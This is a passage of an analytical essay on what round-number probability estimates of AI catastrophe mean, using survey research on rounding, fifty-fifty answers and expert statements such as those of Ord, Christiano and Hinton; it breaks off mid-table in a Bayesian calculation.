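A professional's round number may instead reflect how they made the forecast. *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys* suggests that some participants round because they forecast by judgement rather than with a formal model. According to Dovern and Glas, other research has found that professionals who round report *less* uncertainty than those who don't, and has attributed this to the overconfidence that comes with relying on judgement. If that is right, an expert's round number can be a sign of too much confidence.

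Rounding is more firmly linked to uncertainty among ordinary consumers. Clements contrasts his results with a 2017 study by Binder, who found that nearly half of about 219,000 inflation forecasts by American consumers were multiples of 5 percent. In a separate survey, Binder found that consumers who were less certain about inflation were more likely to round.

### Exact, rounded or a range?

Giustinelli and colleagues measured doubt about a probability directly, which none of the studies above did. In 2016 they added questions about dementia to the Health and Retirement Study, a large national survey of Americans over 50, and analysed answers from 1,255 respondents who had never been diagnosed with it. Interviewers asked each person for the percent chance of developing dementia, then asked the questions about exact numbers, rounding and ranges.

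Nearly half, 47 percent, turned out to hold a range. This includes the 6 or 7 percent who had offered one straight away, before anyone told them it was allowed. Another 14 percent had rounded but had a single number in mind, and 35 percent said that their first answer was exact. The rest didn't fit any category. (Dovern and Glas cite this study as finding that 49 percent of people gave their actual expectations, which adds the people who rounded a single number to those who were exact.)

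The typical range spanned 20 percentage points, and a tenth spanned 80 or more. A first answer of 30 from these people could mean anything from "20 to 40" to "I have very little idea".

People whose first answer was 0 were mostly sure of it, and 73 percent of them called it exact. Even 50, the number most often taken as a sign that someone is unsure, did not go with wider ranges than other answers.

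Some people may have given a range only because the follow-up question suggested it, with sample answers such as "between 30 and 40 percent". The results give this some support. Of the people who gave a number first and a range later, 31 percent gave a range that excluded their original number, about half of them by more than 10 percentage points. Giustinelli and colleagues assume that the later answer is the true belief and the first a hasty approximation, but some people may have had no settled belief and made up a new answer each time.

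Another part of the study suggests that most of the ranges reflected real uncertainty. The interviewers asked respondents about future care, then asked again, telling them to suppose they knew whether they would develop dementia. When first asked for the chance that they would buy long-term care insurance, 42 percent gave a range. This fell to 25 percent when they supposed they would not get dementia, and to 17 percent when they supposed they would. Supplying one missing fact should not have removed about half of the ranges if respondents gave them only to please the interviewer.

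More educated people were less likely to be rounding a single number, but more likely to have a range in mind. So we shouldn't expect a group to hold precise beliefs just because its members are highly trained.

### Why "twenty" can mean "about twenty"

Listeners automatically treat round numbers as approximate. The linguist Krifka gives the example of a road sign for a stop sign 100 metres ahead. Nobody would object if the distance were really 103 metres, but a sign reading "103 metres" would seem strange, and drivers would take the number as exact. In 2002 he gave the name "round numbers, round interpretation" to the principle that round number words tend to have an approximate meaning in measuring and counting.

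People count in steps of different sizes, so someone who says "twenty" could be counting in ones or in tens. Someone who says "nineteen" must be counting in ones, because nineteen is not a multiple of ten.

A listener can still estimate how likely it is that a round number is an approximation. Suppose a party had between 11 and 30 guests, with every number equally likely. A host who counted will say "twenty" only if there were exactly 20, a one in twenty chance. A host who rounds to the nearest ten will say it for anything from 15 to 24, a one in two chance. If both kinds of host are equally common, the odds are ten to one that a host who says "twenty" is approximating.

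This works because the exact host almost never gives a round number, whereas people with a single probability in mind very often do. Imagine 100 people, of whom 50 hold a range and 50 have a single number in mind. If everyone in the first group and 40 people in the second give a round answer, the chance that a person who gives a round answer holds a range is 56 percent (50 out of 90), up only slightly from 50 percent. An answer like 13 is more informative in this example, since only people with a single number in mind would give it.

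A person may also approximate a number they know exactly. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, point out that a teacher with exactly 29 students may say "around 30" because nobody needs the exact figure. They are more interested in a party guest who couldn't count the crowd. She is certain there were between 40 and 100 people, thinks 70 is most likely, and is 80 percent confident the number was between 60 and 80.

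If a speaker who is unsure how many people came says "between 40 and 100", she is sure to be right but conveys very little. "Between 60 and 80" is more useful, but false if 85 people came. "Around 70" avoids both problems, because it rules nothing out and lets the listener infer that she thinks numbers near 70 are more likely than numbers further away. Égré and colleagues note that a bare round number can be used the same way, as when "five o'clock" means about five o'clock.

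A round number is a poor way to convey real ignorance about a probability. A listener who takes "10 percent" to mean "around 10 percent" will conclude that the speaker favours values near 10 over values near 3. That conclusion is wrong if the speaker believes only that the probability is between 2 and 15 percent and favours no value in that range. Such a speaker would do better to say "somewhere between 2 and 15 percent".

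### What carries over to AI catastrophe

No study appears to have asked people who gave a probability of AI catastrophe whether their number was exact, rounded or part of a range. Any claim about whether their round numbers show uncertainty is therefore an inference from studies that asked people about inflation or their own health.

The dementia study is the best guide because it measured doubt about a probability, and its results suggest that ranges are common. Participants gave ranges because they lacked information, even though they had more information than anyone has about AI catastrophe. They knew their age and family history, and millions of people had developed dementia before them. It would be surprising if fewer than half of AI researchers held a range for the chance of human extinction.

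Professional economic forecasters learn every few months how their forecasts turned out, so they can find out whether events they rate at 20% happen less often than events they rate at 25%. They still round to multiples of 5. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe will never have a series of results to learn from. Krosnick's formula also implies that they have little motivation to work out a finer number, because nobody will ever mark it wrong. Rounding to save effort is therefore as plausible as rounding out of doubt.

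Some respondents may not have had a figure in mind before the survey. In *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 3,017 American households for various forecasts and, right after each one, whether they already had an expectation before the survey. About 60 percent said they had one for inflation, but only 30 percent did for the US central bank's main interest rate.

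In a British experiment, people who made up their forecast on the spot were easier to sway. A passing mention of a 20 percent return on an investment, rather than a 2 percent one, raised their forecasts of returns by 4.9 points, compared with 2.6 points for people who already had an expectation. Few of the AI researchers in ESPAI had thought a great deal about AI's social impact. For many of the others, "5 percent" may be the first number that seemed reasonable, rather than a rounded belief or a range.

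What a round number shows also depends on where it falls on the scale. In earlier work on the Health and Retirement Study, Giustinelli and colleagues found that about half of respondents give finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5 percent do the reverse. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are near the bottom, where a person with a definite view could easily say 2 or 3. If someone who uses numbers like these in other answers says 10, that answer may be more deliberate than a 40 would be.

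The closest thing to direct evidence arose by accident in the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, when one of the 44 respondents gave ranges instead of single figures. Nobody asked the other 43 whether they had a range in mind.

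## Does 50 percent mean an even chance or "I don't know"?

A person who says 50 percent may judge that a catastrophe is exactly as likely as not. Or they may mean that they have no idea, as people often do when they say "fifty-fifty" in conversation.

The two meanings can lead to different answers when the question lists more outcomes. A person with no idea whether AI will cause human extinction may say 50 percent when asked a yes-or-no question, but 20 percent when asked to divide 100 percent among five possible futures, one of which is extinction. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is even has no reason to change their answer when more outcomes are listed.

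### Who says fifty-fifty

Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found an odd spike at 50 in surveys that asked people how likely they were to suffer fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In their own two studies, the spike appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves and vanished when they answered on a scale with printed options. The response format doesn't affect the risk itself, so many of those 50s were probably not estimates.

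A randomised experiment in the Netherlands gave a similar result. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, asked a representative sample about the chances of dying, getting the flu and other health events. Some people typed a number and others clicked on a line running from 0 to 100. Those who clicked gave fewer 50s, and also fewer 0s and 100s, especially if they were not good with numbers.

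How often people say 50 also depends on the topic and the respondent. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, found more 50s when a question was about one individual's risk than when it was about the percentage of a population that would be affected. People also said 50 more often about events they felt they couldn't control. Children, less educated adults and less numerate people were the most likely to say 50.

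These findings suggest that questions about AI catastrophe should attract fifty-fifty answers, because the event is a one-off, few people feel they control it, and ESPAI has respondents type their answers. But AI researchers are numerate and highly educated, which should make them less prone to such answers. A 50 in a poll of the general public therefore probably means "I don't know" more often than a 50 from an AI researcher does.

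### Asking what a 50 meant

The simplest way to find out what people mean by 50 percent is to ask them. *HRS 2020 -- Section P* (2020), the Health and Retirement Study's questionnaire on expectations, includes a follow-up to some questions for anyone who answers exactly 50. For example, a person who gives a 50 percent chance of living to 75 is then asked whether dying before 75 is about as likely as living to 75 or beyond, or whether they are "just unsure about the chances."

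Most people who answer 50 percent say they are unsure, at least when the question is about the stock market. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, reports that in the 2008 round 3,399 people gave a 50 percent chance that shares would rise over the next year. When asked what they meant, 2,124 of them, or 62 percent, said they were unsure.

That figure may be too high, because the two replies don't exclude each other. Someone who thinks a rise and a fall are about equally likely can also feel unsure about it, but has to pick one reply. The follow-up also goes only to people who said 50, so it can't show whether people who said 40 were any surer.

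Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, avoided the second problem by asking about every answer. Their 1,020 respondents judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether each number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. They chose "don't know" more often for 50 than for other numbers. The numbers they labeled "don't know" were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists than those they called good estimates, which suggests that the label marked a real difference between answers.

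*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* tells people beforehand what 50 should mean, but a definition can't show whether they used the number that way.

Some answers of 50 may also fall between an estimate and "I don't know." Giustinelli and colleagues describe a conjecture by Lillard and Willis that people have a range of probabilities in mind and report whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to the most plausible one. Someone who leans towards 35 percent would then say 50. That answer is too high, but we can still infer from it that the person doesn't think the chance is close to zero.

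### Separating the 50s without asking

Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, tried to estimate how many 50s are non-answers from the pattern of answers alone. They used four questions from the Health and Retirement Study, with data on 14,584 people from 1994 to 2006. In their model, a person declines to answer, gives a 50 unrelated to any probability, or decides to report a probability. People who report one round it to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

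The model can separate 50s that are rounded beliefs from 50s that mean "I don't know" because rounding also affects other parts of the scale. Someone who rounds to the nearest 50 reports a belief of 40 as 50, but also reports 15 as 0 and 85 as 100. If such rounding produced most of the 50s, there should be many 0s and 100s too. When there are few, the model counts much of the surplus of 50s as non-answers.

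| Event | Answered 50 | Estimated to be non-answers |
|---|---|---|
| A health problem limits your work within 10 years | 31.8% | 22.1% |
| You work full-time after age 62 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| You receive an inheritance within 10 years | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| You leave an inheritance of $10,000 or more | 6.7% | 0.05% |

Both columns give shares of the people who were asked the question in its latest round. Roughly 70 percent of the 50s about health meant "I don't know," compared with hardly any of those about leaving an inheritance. One likely reason is that people can judge what they will leave from their house and savings, but have no such guide to their future health. The risk of AI catastrophe seems more like the health question in this respect.

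The model assumes that underlying beliefs follow a smooth bell curve, cut off at 0 and 100. If an unusually large number of workers really thought the chance of a health problem was even, the model would wrongly classify many of them as having no answer. Still, people who tended to skip a question also tended to give the 50s that the model counts as non-answers, as one would expect if some people answer 50 instead of skipping. On the health question, college graduates were 8 or 9 percentage points less likely to give such a 50 than otherwise similar people who had stopped at high school.

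Gouret looked for people who contradicted themselves. In three rounds of an American survey between 1999 and 2001, people imagined investing $1,000 in a stock fund and gave the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later. They then gave the chance that it would be worth more than a particular sum, which was often no higher than their own lowest amount. Someone who has just said the investment would be worth at least $1,050 should be almost certain that it will be worth more than $1,000, so if they answer 50 percent, they can hardly be reporting a settled belief.

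About two thirds of the 50s failed this test. Gouret left the rest unclassified because they came from people whose range included the sum, so a 50 could make sense. The result depends heavily on the cutoff, though. In a case like the one above, Gouret expected an answer of at least 90 percent and called an answer uninformative if it missed by 40 points or more. A 50 misses by exactly 40, so with a slightly higher cutoff the method could not have called any of the 50s uninformative.

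Some answers other than 50 were also uninformative. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2017) reports in the abstract of its published version that 50s made up no more than 70 percent of the uninformative answers identified. The counts in the working paper give 62 percent for everyone who answered the first probability question, and 74 percent for a smaller group whose answers were complete and consistent enough for further analysis. Most of the other uninformative answers were multiples of 5 or 10. This fits the dementia study, in which people who first said 50 had no wider ranges than people who gave other numbers.

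Deleting only the uninformative 50s leaves a good deal of noise. Gouret checked how closely people's expected returns followed the risk they saw in the stock market. In the first of the three rounds, perceived risk accounted for 11 percent of the variation in expected returns among everyone the method could classify. This rose to 43 percent without the uninformative 50s, and to more than 60 percent without any of the uninformative answers.

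### Twelve 50s among 100 answers

Suppose 100 people give a probability of AI catastrophe. Twelve say 50 percent, and six of those twelve mean "no idea". Among the other 88, whose answers are invented to resemble a typical survey, 30 say 1 percent, 25 say 5 percent, 20 say 10 percent, 10 say 20 percent and 3 say 90 percent.

| | All 100 answers | Without the six "no idea" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.25% | 12.0% |
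| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Share answering 50% or more | 15% | 9.6% |

The six "no idea" answers add more than two percentage points to the mean and more than five to the share of answers at 50 or above. They don't affect the median because 25 people answered 5 percent, and removing six answers from the top moves the midpoint down only three places. But if six of those 25 people had said 10 percent, the median would be 10 percent with the "no idea" answers and 5 percent without them.

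The analyst only needs to know that six of the twelve people had no idea, not which six, because all twelve gave the same number. But removing them assumes that their beliefs, if they had any, would average about the same as everyone else's. If their beliefs could be anything from 0 to 100, the mean for all 100 people could be anywhere from 11.25 to 17.25 percent. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, consider redistributing the surplus 50s instead. This keeps everyone in the sample, but the analyst has to decide where on the scale to move those answers.

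### The rise in answers of at least 50 percent

The share of ESPAI respondents who put at least 50 percent on an extremely bad outcome rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. Grace calls this the most notable change between the two sets of answers.

That share includes answers of 60 or 95 as well as 50, and nobody asked the people who wrote 50 what they meant.

The question's five-way split offers some protection against fifty-fifty answers. A person with no idea might well write 20 for each outcome, and someone who thought AI was equally likely to turn out good or bad might split the bad half between "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". But a person could also write 50 for "extremely good" and 50 for "extremely bad". That person may not know what to expect, or may believe the outcome will be extreme one way or the other. ESPAI's separate extinction questions offer less protection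 because they ask for a single number.

The rise is hard to explain as a habit of speech, even on pessimistic assumptions. Suppose everyone in the 9 percent wrote exactly 50, and 62 percent of them were merely unsure, as with the stock market question. That leaves 3.4 percent of respondents who meant an even chance, compared with 1.1 percent in 2016 after the same correction, so the share would still have tripled. Habit could explain the rise only if AI researchers had become much more likely to say "fifty-fifty" when they had no idea. That could have happened if rapid progress made previously confident people unsure, but there is no direct evidence for it.

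The share of respondents who put at least 50 percent on the extremely bad outcome rose to 9 percent in 2022 but was probably lower in 2023. About one in ten put at least 25 percent on it that year, and some of them must have written 25, 30 or 40.

Whether respondents who answered 50 percent meant an even chance or "I don't know" matters more for the mean than for the median. In 2022 the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 14 percent and the median was 5 percent. The 9 percent of respondents who answered 50 or above accounted for at least 4.5 of the mean's 14 percentage points.

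### The case for taking a 50 at face value

An answer of 50 percent can be a considered estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI systems able to overpower humanity will exist this century, and a 65 percent chance that, if they do, people will permanently lose control of them. Multiplying the two gives 52 percent, which the person could fairly round to 50. An analyst who deletes this answer as noise discards a belief that humanity is about as likely as not to lose control of its future, which is among the most alarming judgements in the survey.

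Some people who work on AI risk believe the probability is close to 50 percent. One answered 48 and 56 percent in the 2021 survey, and 48 is too specific to mean "I don't know". At the February 2026 summit, about a quarter of respondents answered 50 percent or more, some well above 50. Since people hold beliefs on both sides of 50, some probably believe 50 itself.

A 50 is more likely to mean "I don't know" when few people give nearby answers. If a survey has many 40s and 60s, its 50s may be rounded estimates of nearby probabilities. If nearly everyone answers below 20 and there is a separate spike at 50, the pattern looks more like the one in the breast cancer surveys. Even then, some of those who answered 50 may be a worried minority who do mean an even chance.

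A researcher who can't say whether AI will cause extinction hasn't endorsed 50 percent, but hasn't endorsed a low figure like 1 percent either. Dropping that researcher from the sample and reporting the lower mean makes the group look more reassured than it is.

ESPAI's published answers allow a rough check, because most respondents answered both the five-outcome question and one of the extinction questions. Someone who gave extinction or disempowerment a 50 percent chance, but an extremely bad outcome only 20 percent, probably didn't firmly believe the chance was even. Someone who wrote 50 both times is more likely to have meant an even chance.

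## Do 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent mean "small but not negligible"?

A person who says "5 percent" may only mean that an AI catastrophe is unlikely but worth worrying about. If so, they would say "5 percent" just as readily for a chance of 3 or 8 percent, because all three feel like the same kind of risk.

Some people give the category but not a number. In an October 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that the chance was above zero and "big enough to take seriously". In February 2024, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, similarly called the risk "worth researching really carefully". In a survey that required a percentage, either of them would have had to turn his phrase into a figure, and 5 or 10 percent would have been an easy choice.

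Survey analysts translate numbers into words. The ESPAI medians for extinction in 2023 were 5 or 10 percent, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that most AI researchers saw a "nontrivial risk" of extinction or a similar catastrophe. That summary is fair, since most respondents typed 5 or more. But if they typed 5 to mean "nontrivial", the analysts have only turned the answer back into words.

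### Could "5 percent" mean one in a million?

A stronger version of this idea is that respondents mean a far smaller chance than they write. AI researchers seldom estimate the probability of very rare events, and a request for a percentage may lead them to think in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million might then write 5 because it looks small. One experiment offers some support, as members of the public gave far lower probabilities of extinction after seeing example odds of rare events.

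Katja Grace addresses this objection in AI Impacts' FAQ and thinks it is unlikely to matter much for ESPAI. She argues that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001 percent but feels they must enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would choose 5.

She also points to the larger answers. Many respondents gave 10, 20 or 50 percent, and anyone who thinks that an answer of 5 percent means next to nothing has to explain those answers too. They could also be confused attempts to express tiny probabilities, but that is hard to believe of 50 percent. If they are sincere and only the 5s are confused, the true beliefs would have an odd gap, with many people above 10 percent, many near zero and few around 5.

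The point about whole numbers is the stronger of the two. A gap in the middle wouldn't be so odd when opinion is split between people who think the danger is absurd and people who think it is grave.

Grace's remaining argument is that if 5 percent were a mistake by people with no feel for small probabilities, those who have thought about the subject for longer should give lower figures. In 2023 the median for extinction was 9 percent among respondents who said they had thought a lot about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society, and 5 percent among those who had thought about it little. This difference is the opposite of what we would expect if 5 percent were a mistake, but it doesn't show that thinking about the topic raises the estimate, since people may think about it because it worries them. Thinking may even have lowered their estimates, if they started with much higher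 ones.

She concedes that many of the 0s and 1s may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but says this doesn't change the median and barely changes the mean. For example, if a fifth of all respondents wrote 1 when they believed something very close to 0, correcting their answers would lower the mean by 0.2 percentage points, from 9 to 8.8 on the question about extremely bad outcomes. The median would stay at 5, because these people are below it either way.

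The concession matters more for interpreting an individual's answer. If "1 percent" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, a listener learns little from it except that the speaker won't rule out catastrophe. The second reading is therefore most plausible for people who say 1 percent.

### What a 5 can still be

Grace's argument does not rule out a milder version, in which people who believe 3 or 8 percent say 5. Someone who believes 0.0001 percent would have to pass over 0 and 1, both better answers, to reach 5, but no commonly used answer lies between 5 and either 3 or 8.

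Someone who has no figure in mind and only thinks "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it" could also arrive at 5 percent by elimination. Writing 0 would contradict that thought, 1 might sound dismissive and 20 might sound alarmed.

The larger answers count against the slip theory, but not against this version. If 5 can mean "small but real", then 10 can mean "worrying" and 50 can mean "it could go either way". People who used percentages as labels in this way would give plenty of answers above 10.

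### Sounding like a scientist or a crank

If a number is a label, speakers may choose it partly for how it sounds. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran the 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk. In the online discussion of its results, he suggested a reason published estimates might be lower than private ones. He wrote that someone who calls a new danger "low-probability, but still high enough to warrant concern" tends to sound like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it probable sounds like a crank predicting doomsday. He thought the same pressure had led many scientists and institutions to understate the risk of COVID in early 2020.

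Pressure like this could produce a heap. People who believe 30 or 60 percent would come down to the highest number that still sounds sober. People who believe half a percent, but want others to take the risk seriously, might come up to it. (Bensinger described only the first group.)

He listed other reasons too. Pessimists may fear starting a panic or being accused of it. They may not want the work of defending an unusual view. And if the first few people to publish estimates happened to be optimists, other optimists may have felt freer to follow. That last reason would lower the published figures even if everyone who spoke was frank.

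Another participant in the discussion had noticed the effect in their own answers. After two conversations with people likely to be put off by high figures, they realised they had unintentionally given probabilities that were unusually low for them. The figures were for the arrival of transformative AI within ten years and similar questions, so this is an example of the same habit on a related subject.

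In a separate exchange, Bensinger described how a lower bound can replace an estimate. A writer arguing for some action may say "at least 10 percent" because that is easier to defend than a best guess and is enough to justify the action, and readers then remember the 10. His example was a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, about the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Hubinger's "above 10 percent" for the death of all humans has the same form.

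Michael Aird, who had collected published estimates of existential risk in a database, was not convinced by the social account. If people lower their estimates in public, he argued, anonymous surveys should give higher estimates than public statements do. Yet three earlier anonymous surveys had given notably lower figures than Bensinger's survey, whose medians were 20 and 30 percent.

| Survey | Who answered | Median for AI |
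|---|---|---|
| 2008 | people at a conference on global catastrophic risks | 5% |
| 2016 | authors at AI conferences (the first ESPAI) | 5% |
| 2020 | researchers in AI safety and long-term strategy | 10% |

Aird concluded that the 2021 survey was probably unusual, either in attracting people with high estimates or in encouraging respondents to give them.

Differences between the groups weaken this counter-evidence. In Bensinger's survey, 5 of the 27 people who named an employer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. The median answer to Bensinger's second question was 70 percent among the institute's employees, but it was still 26 percent among people who named some other employer, so this is only part of the explanation.

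The 2020 survey also used a different answer format, in which respondents chose from a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90. Bensinger pointed out that such a list suggests to respondents that low answers are normal. The 2008 and 2016 surveys asked different kinds of people about different events, and neither is a good guide to what AI safety researchers privately thought in 2021.

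Anonymity may not remove the pressure either. The participant who had noticed their own figures dropping also remembered feeling uneasy about writing 65 percent in the anonymous 2020 survey when they expected respected colleagues to write 10. They kept their answer, but someone else might have lowered theirs.

In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80 percent of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a permanent, drastic loss from unsolved technical problems. In his 2021 survey, 11 of the 19 respondents who came closest to that description (58 percent) did so. He thought opinion had probably shifted in the meantime, but he also took the result as a reason to doubt his original claim.

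All these comparisons are between different people. A proper test of the social account would compare what the same person says in public and in private. Until someone runs that test, the account is a reasonable explanation of some public remarks. It doesn't explain the heap at 5 in ESPAI well, because respondents typed their answers knowing that the results would be anonymous.

### How people explain their own figures

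A few people have explained their well-known estimates. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) quotes him as saying that his estimates are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", and that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

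A reader's comment below Aird's post explains where the 3 might come from. Suppose Ord rounded to the nearest power of ten (1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000). On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between two neighboring powers is about 3.2 (the square root of 10) times the lower one, so rounding would change an estimate by at most a factor of about 3. "1 in 10" would then cover everything from about 3 to 32 percent. Ord didn't always round so coarsely, since he gave 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 for two other groups of risks. Aird thought even a factor of 3 sounded surprisingly precise for this subject.

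Ord also discusses a sceptical reader who puts the risk at 1 in 100. He says that he and this reader may not be far apart in practice, because a risk of either size would be a key global priority. He therefore puts 1 percent and 10 percent in the same category for deciding whether to act, though he still treats them as different estimates.

In April 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He also gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of people building powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. He told readers to treat these numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after.

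Half a significant figure is partly a joke, but it would allow about three distinct values between 10 and 99 percent. One significant figure allows nine values in that range (10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90), and two allow ninety. Each extra figure multiplies the number of values by ten, so removing half a figure divides nine by the square root of 10, which leaves about three. The focal numbers 10, 20 and 50 are three values in that range. By his own account, Christiano's 22 and 46 are therefore about as precise as other people's 20 and 50.

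In the comments he added that his figures contribute little beyond quantifying a "basic stance", which is close to the second reading. But his numbers also conveyed more than a single label could. He gave 11 percent for most humans dying because of an AI takeover, half his figure for the takeover itself, which shows he thought many takeovers would leave most people alive.

Geoffrey Hinton has described the risk both in words and as a number. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* reproduces part of a March 2023 CBS interview in which the interviewer asked him for the chance that AI wipes out humanity. He said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and settled on "not inconceivable".

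In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent. He said he didn't give that figure publicly because other people thought the risk was lower, and taking into account the views of everyone he knew would make it 10 to 20 percent. In 2025, according to TechSpot, he was still giving 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI takes control from humans.

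Hinton may have lowered his figure because he took his colleagues' disagreement as evidence that he was wrong, which is sensible. Someone who believes 50 percent, and gives three times as much weight to colleagues who average 5 percent, arrives at about 16 percent. His 10 to 20 percent would then be a sincere, considered judgement rather than a way of keeping an extreme opinion to himself under social pressure. A reader who sees only the published figure can't tell that Hinton's estimate before accounting for his colleagues' views is more than twice as high.

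The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also described how he arrived at a small round figure. In July 2023 he put the probability of AI catastrophe at about 20 percent. His inputs included a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a chance of more than 50 percent that AI, or people using it, would turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25 percent, so he must have adjusted for something else or rounded down.

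Carlsmith's chain of probabilities, described earlier, ended at about 5 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He called the figure highly unstable and gave a range from 0.1 to 40 percent. In a reply to critics, he defended using numbers, arguing that a phrase like "high enough to worry about" gives people less to disagree with. His 5 percent is as round as any answer in ESPAI, but he chose a number specifically to avoid a verbal label.

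In 2022, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent if transformative AI arrived soon. Lists of P(doom) figures give his estimate as "10–90%", but he used the two numbers to mark where he thought confidence became unreasonable.

These explanations cover much of what a small round number can mean: an order of magnitude, a stance, an average over colleagues, the result of a calculation, or a boundary. But they come from people who are unusually fond of probabilities. The typical ESPAI respondent had about 16 minutes for the whole survey, and probably put less work into an answer of 5 percent than Carlsmith did.

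### What each reading predicts

The three readings lead to different expectations about how people's answers should behave.

| | The speaker is unsure | "Small but not negligible" | Considered judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5s and 10s against 3s and 7s | Many more 5s and 10s, mainly from people with wide ranges | Many more 5s and 10s, even from people who give fine numbers elsewhere | As many 3s and 7s as the person's other answers would suggest |
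| Public against private answers | About the same | Public answers closer to whatever sounds sober | About the same |
| A narrower event | Little change, or an erratic one | The same number, if the same phrase still fits | A lower number |
| New evidence | Small changes disappear among day-to-day swings | No change for a long time, then a jump | Gradual change |

Researchers could check the first row with ESPAI's public data by comparing each person's figures for extinction with the probabilities they typed in the timing questions. If people who write 12 or 37 in the timing questions still write 5 or 10 for extinction, that would support the second reading. No one appears to have published this comparison. The only evidence on public and private answers is Aird's comparison of different groups.

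ESPAI offers a test of the third row because it randomly assigned three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5 percent both for extinction at any time and for the narrower event of extinction within 100 years, as one would expect if the same phrase fits both. But the mean and the share of people giving at least 10 percent were somewhat lower for the narrower event, so the time limit seems to have made a modest difference to some people.

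The version about humans losing control of AI is also narrower than the general one, so its probability can't be higher. Yet its median answer was twice as high, and its mean was higher too. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the words "inability to control" brought a vivid danger to mind, and people who would otherwise have given a number meaning "small" gave one meaning "worrying". That fits the second reading better than the third, although the wording could sway an unsure person just as easily.

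Some individuals did adjust their numbers to the event, which they wouldn't have done if the numbers were only labels. In the comments on the 2021 survey, one respondent who had answered 50 percent said that a narrower interpretation of the question would lower it to about 15. Another would have gone from 56 to 38 on a literal reading, and a third from 96 to about 85 if one kind of failure didn't count. But these are three people out of 44, and the people who write such comments probably weighed the question most carefully.

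The evidence on the last row is mixed. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the forecast date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, the same as in 2016, which would fit a label that people saw no reason to change. However, other measures of the same answers did move. The mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of people giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. A large heap at 5 percent can also keep the median there, whatever people's reasons for choosing that number.

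The median also hasn't always been 5 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2019 survey that asked researchers from two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes, and the median for the extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. If 5 percent were the field's way of writing "small", the 2019 respondents should have used it too.

Each of these surveys drew a new sample, so a change in the results may reflect who answered. If LEAP asks the same people the same question in several waves, their answers could show whether individuals move from 5 to 6 percent or stay at 5 for years and then jump to 10.

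## Can a round figure be a precise judgement, and what does rounding cost?

If someone weighs the evidence and concludes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, any other number would misstate their belief. So roundness alone doesn't prove that a figure is vague. But a round figure is more likely to be vague than one that isn't round, and with a few assumptions we can work out how much more likely.

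### How likely is a "10" to be exact?

Suppose some people report their beliefs to the nearest 1 percent, others to the nearest 5 and others to the nearest 10. The first group says "10" only for beliefs between 9.5 and 10.5, the second for beliefs between 7.5 and 12.5, and the third for beliefs between 5 and 15. If every belief from 0 to 100 is equally common, the chances that a person in each group says "10" are 1, 5 and 10 percent respectively.

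Bayes' rule combines these chances with how common each habit is. Nobody knows that for AI researchers, but a large forecasting tournament on world politics gives a rough idea. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that 49 percent of the tournament's forecasts were multiples of 10 and another 25 percent were other multiples of 5. The remaining 26 percent must have come from people who report to the nearest 1. They also give a multiple of 5 one time in five, so they account for 26/0.8, or 32.5 percent, of all forecasts. Similar arithmetic gives 43.5 percent for people who report to the nearest 5 and 24 percent for those who report to the nearest 10.

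| Reports to the nearest | Share of forecasts | Chance of saying "10" | Product | Share of all 10s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32.5% | 1% | 0.325% | 7% |
| 5% | 43.5% | 5% | 2.175% | 44% |
| 10% | 24% | 10% | 2.4% | 49% |

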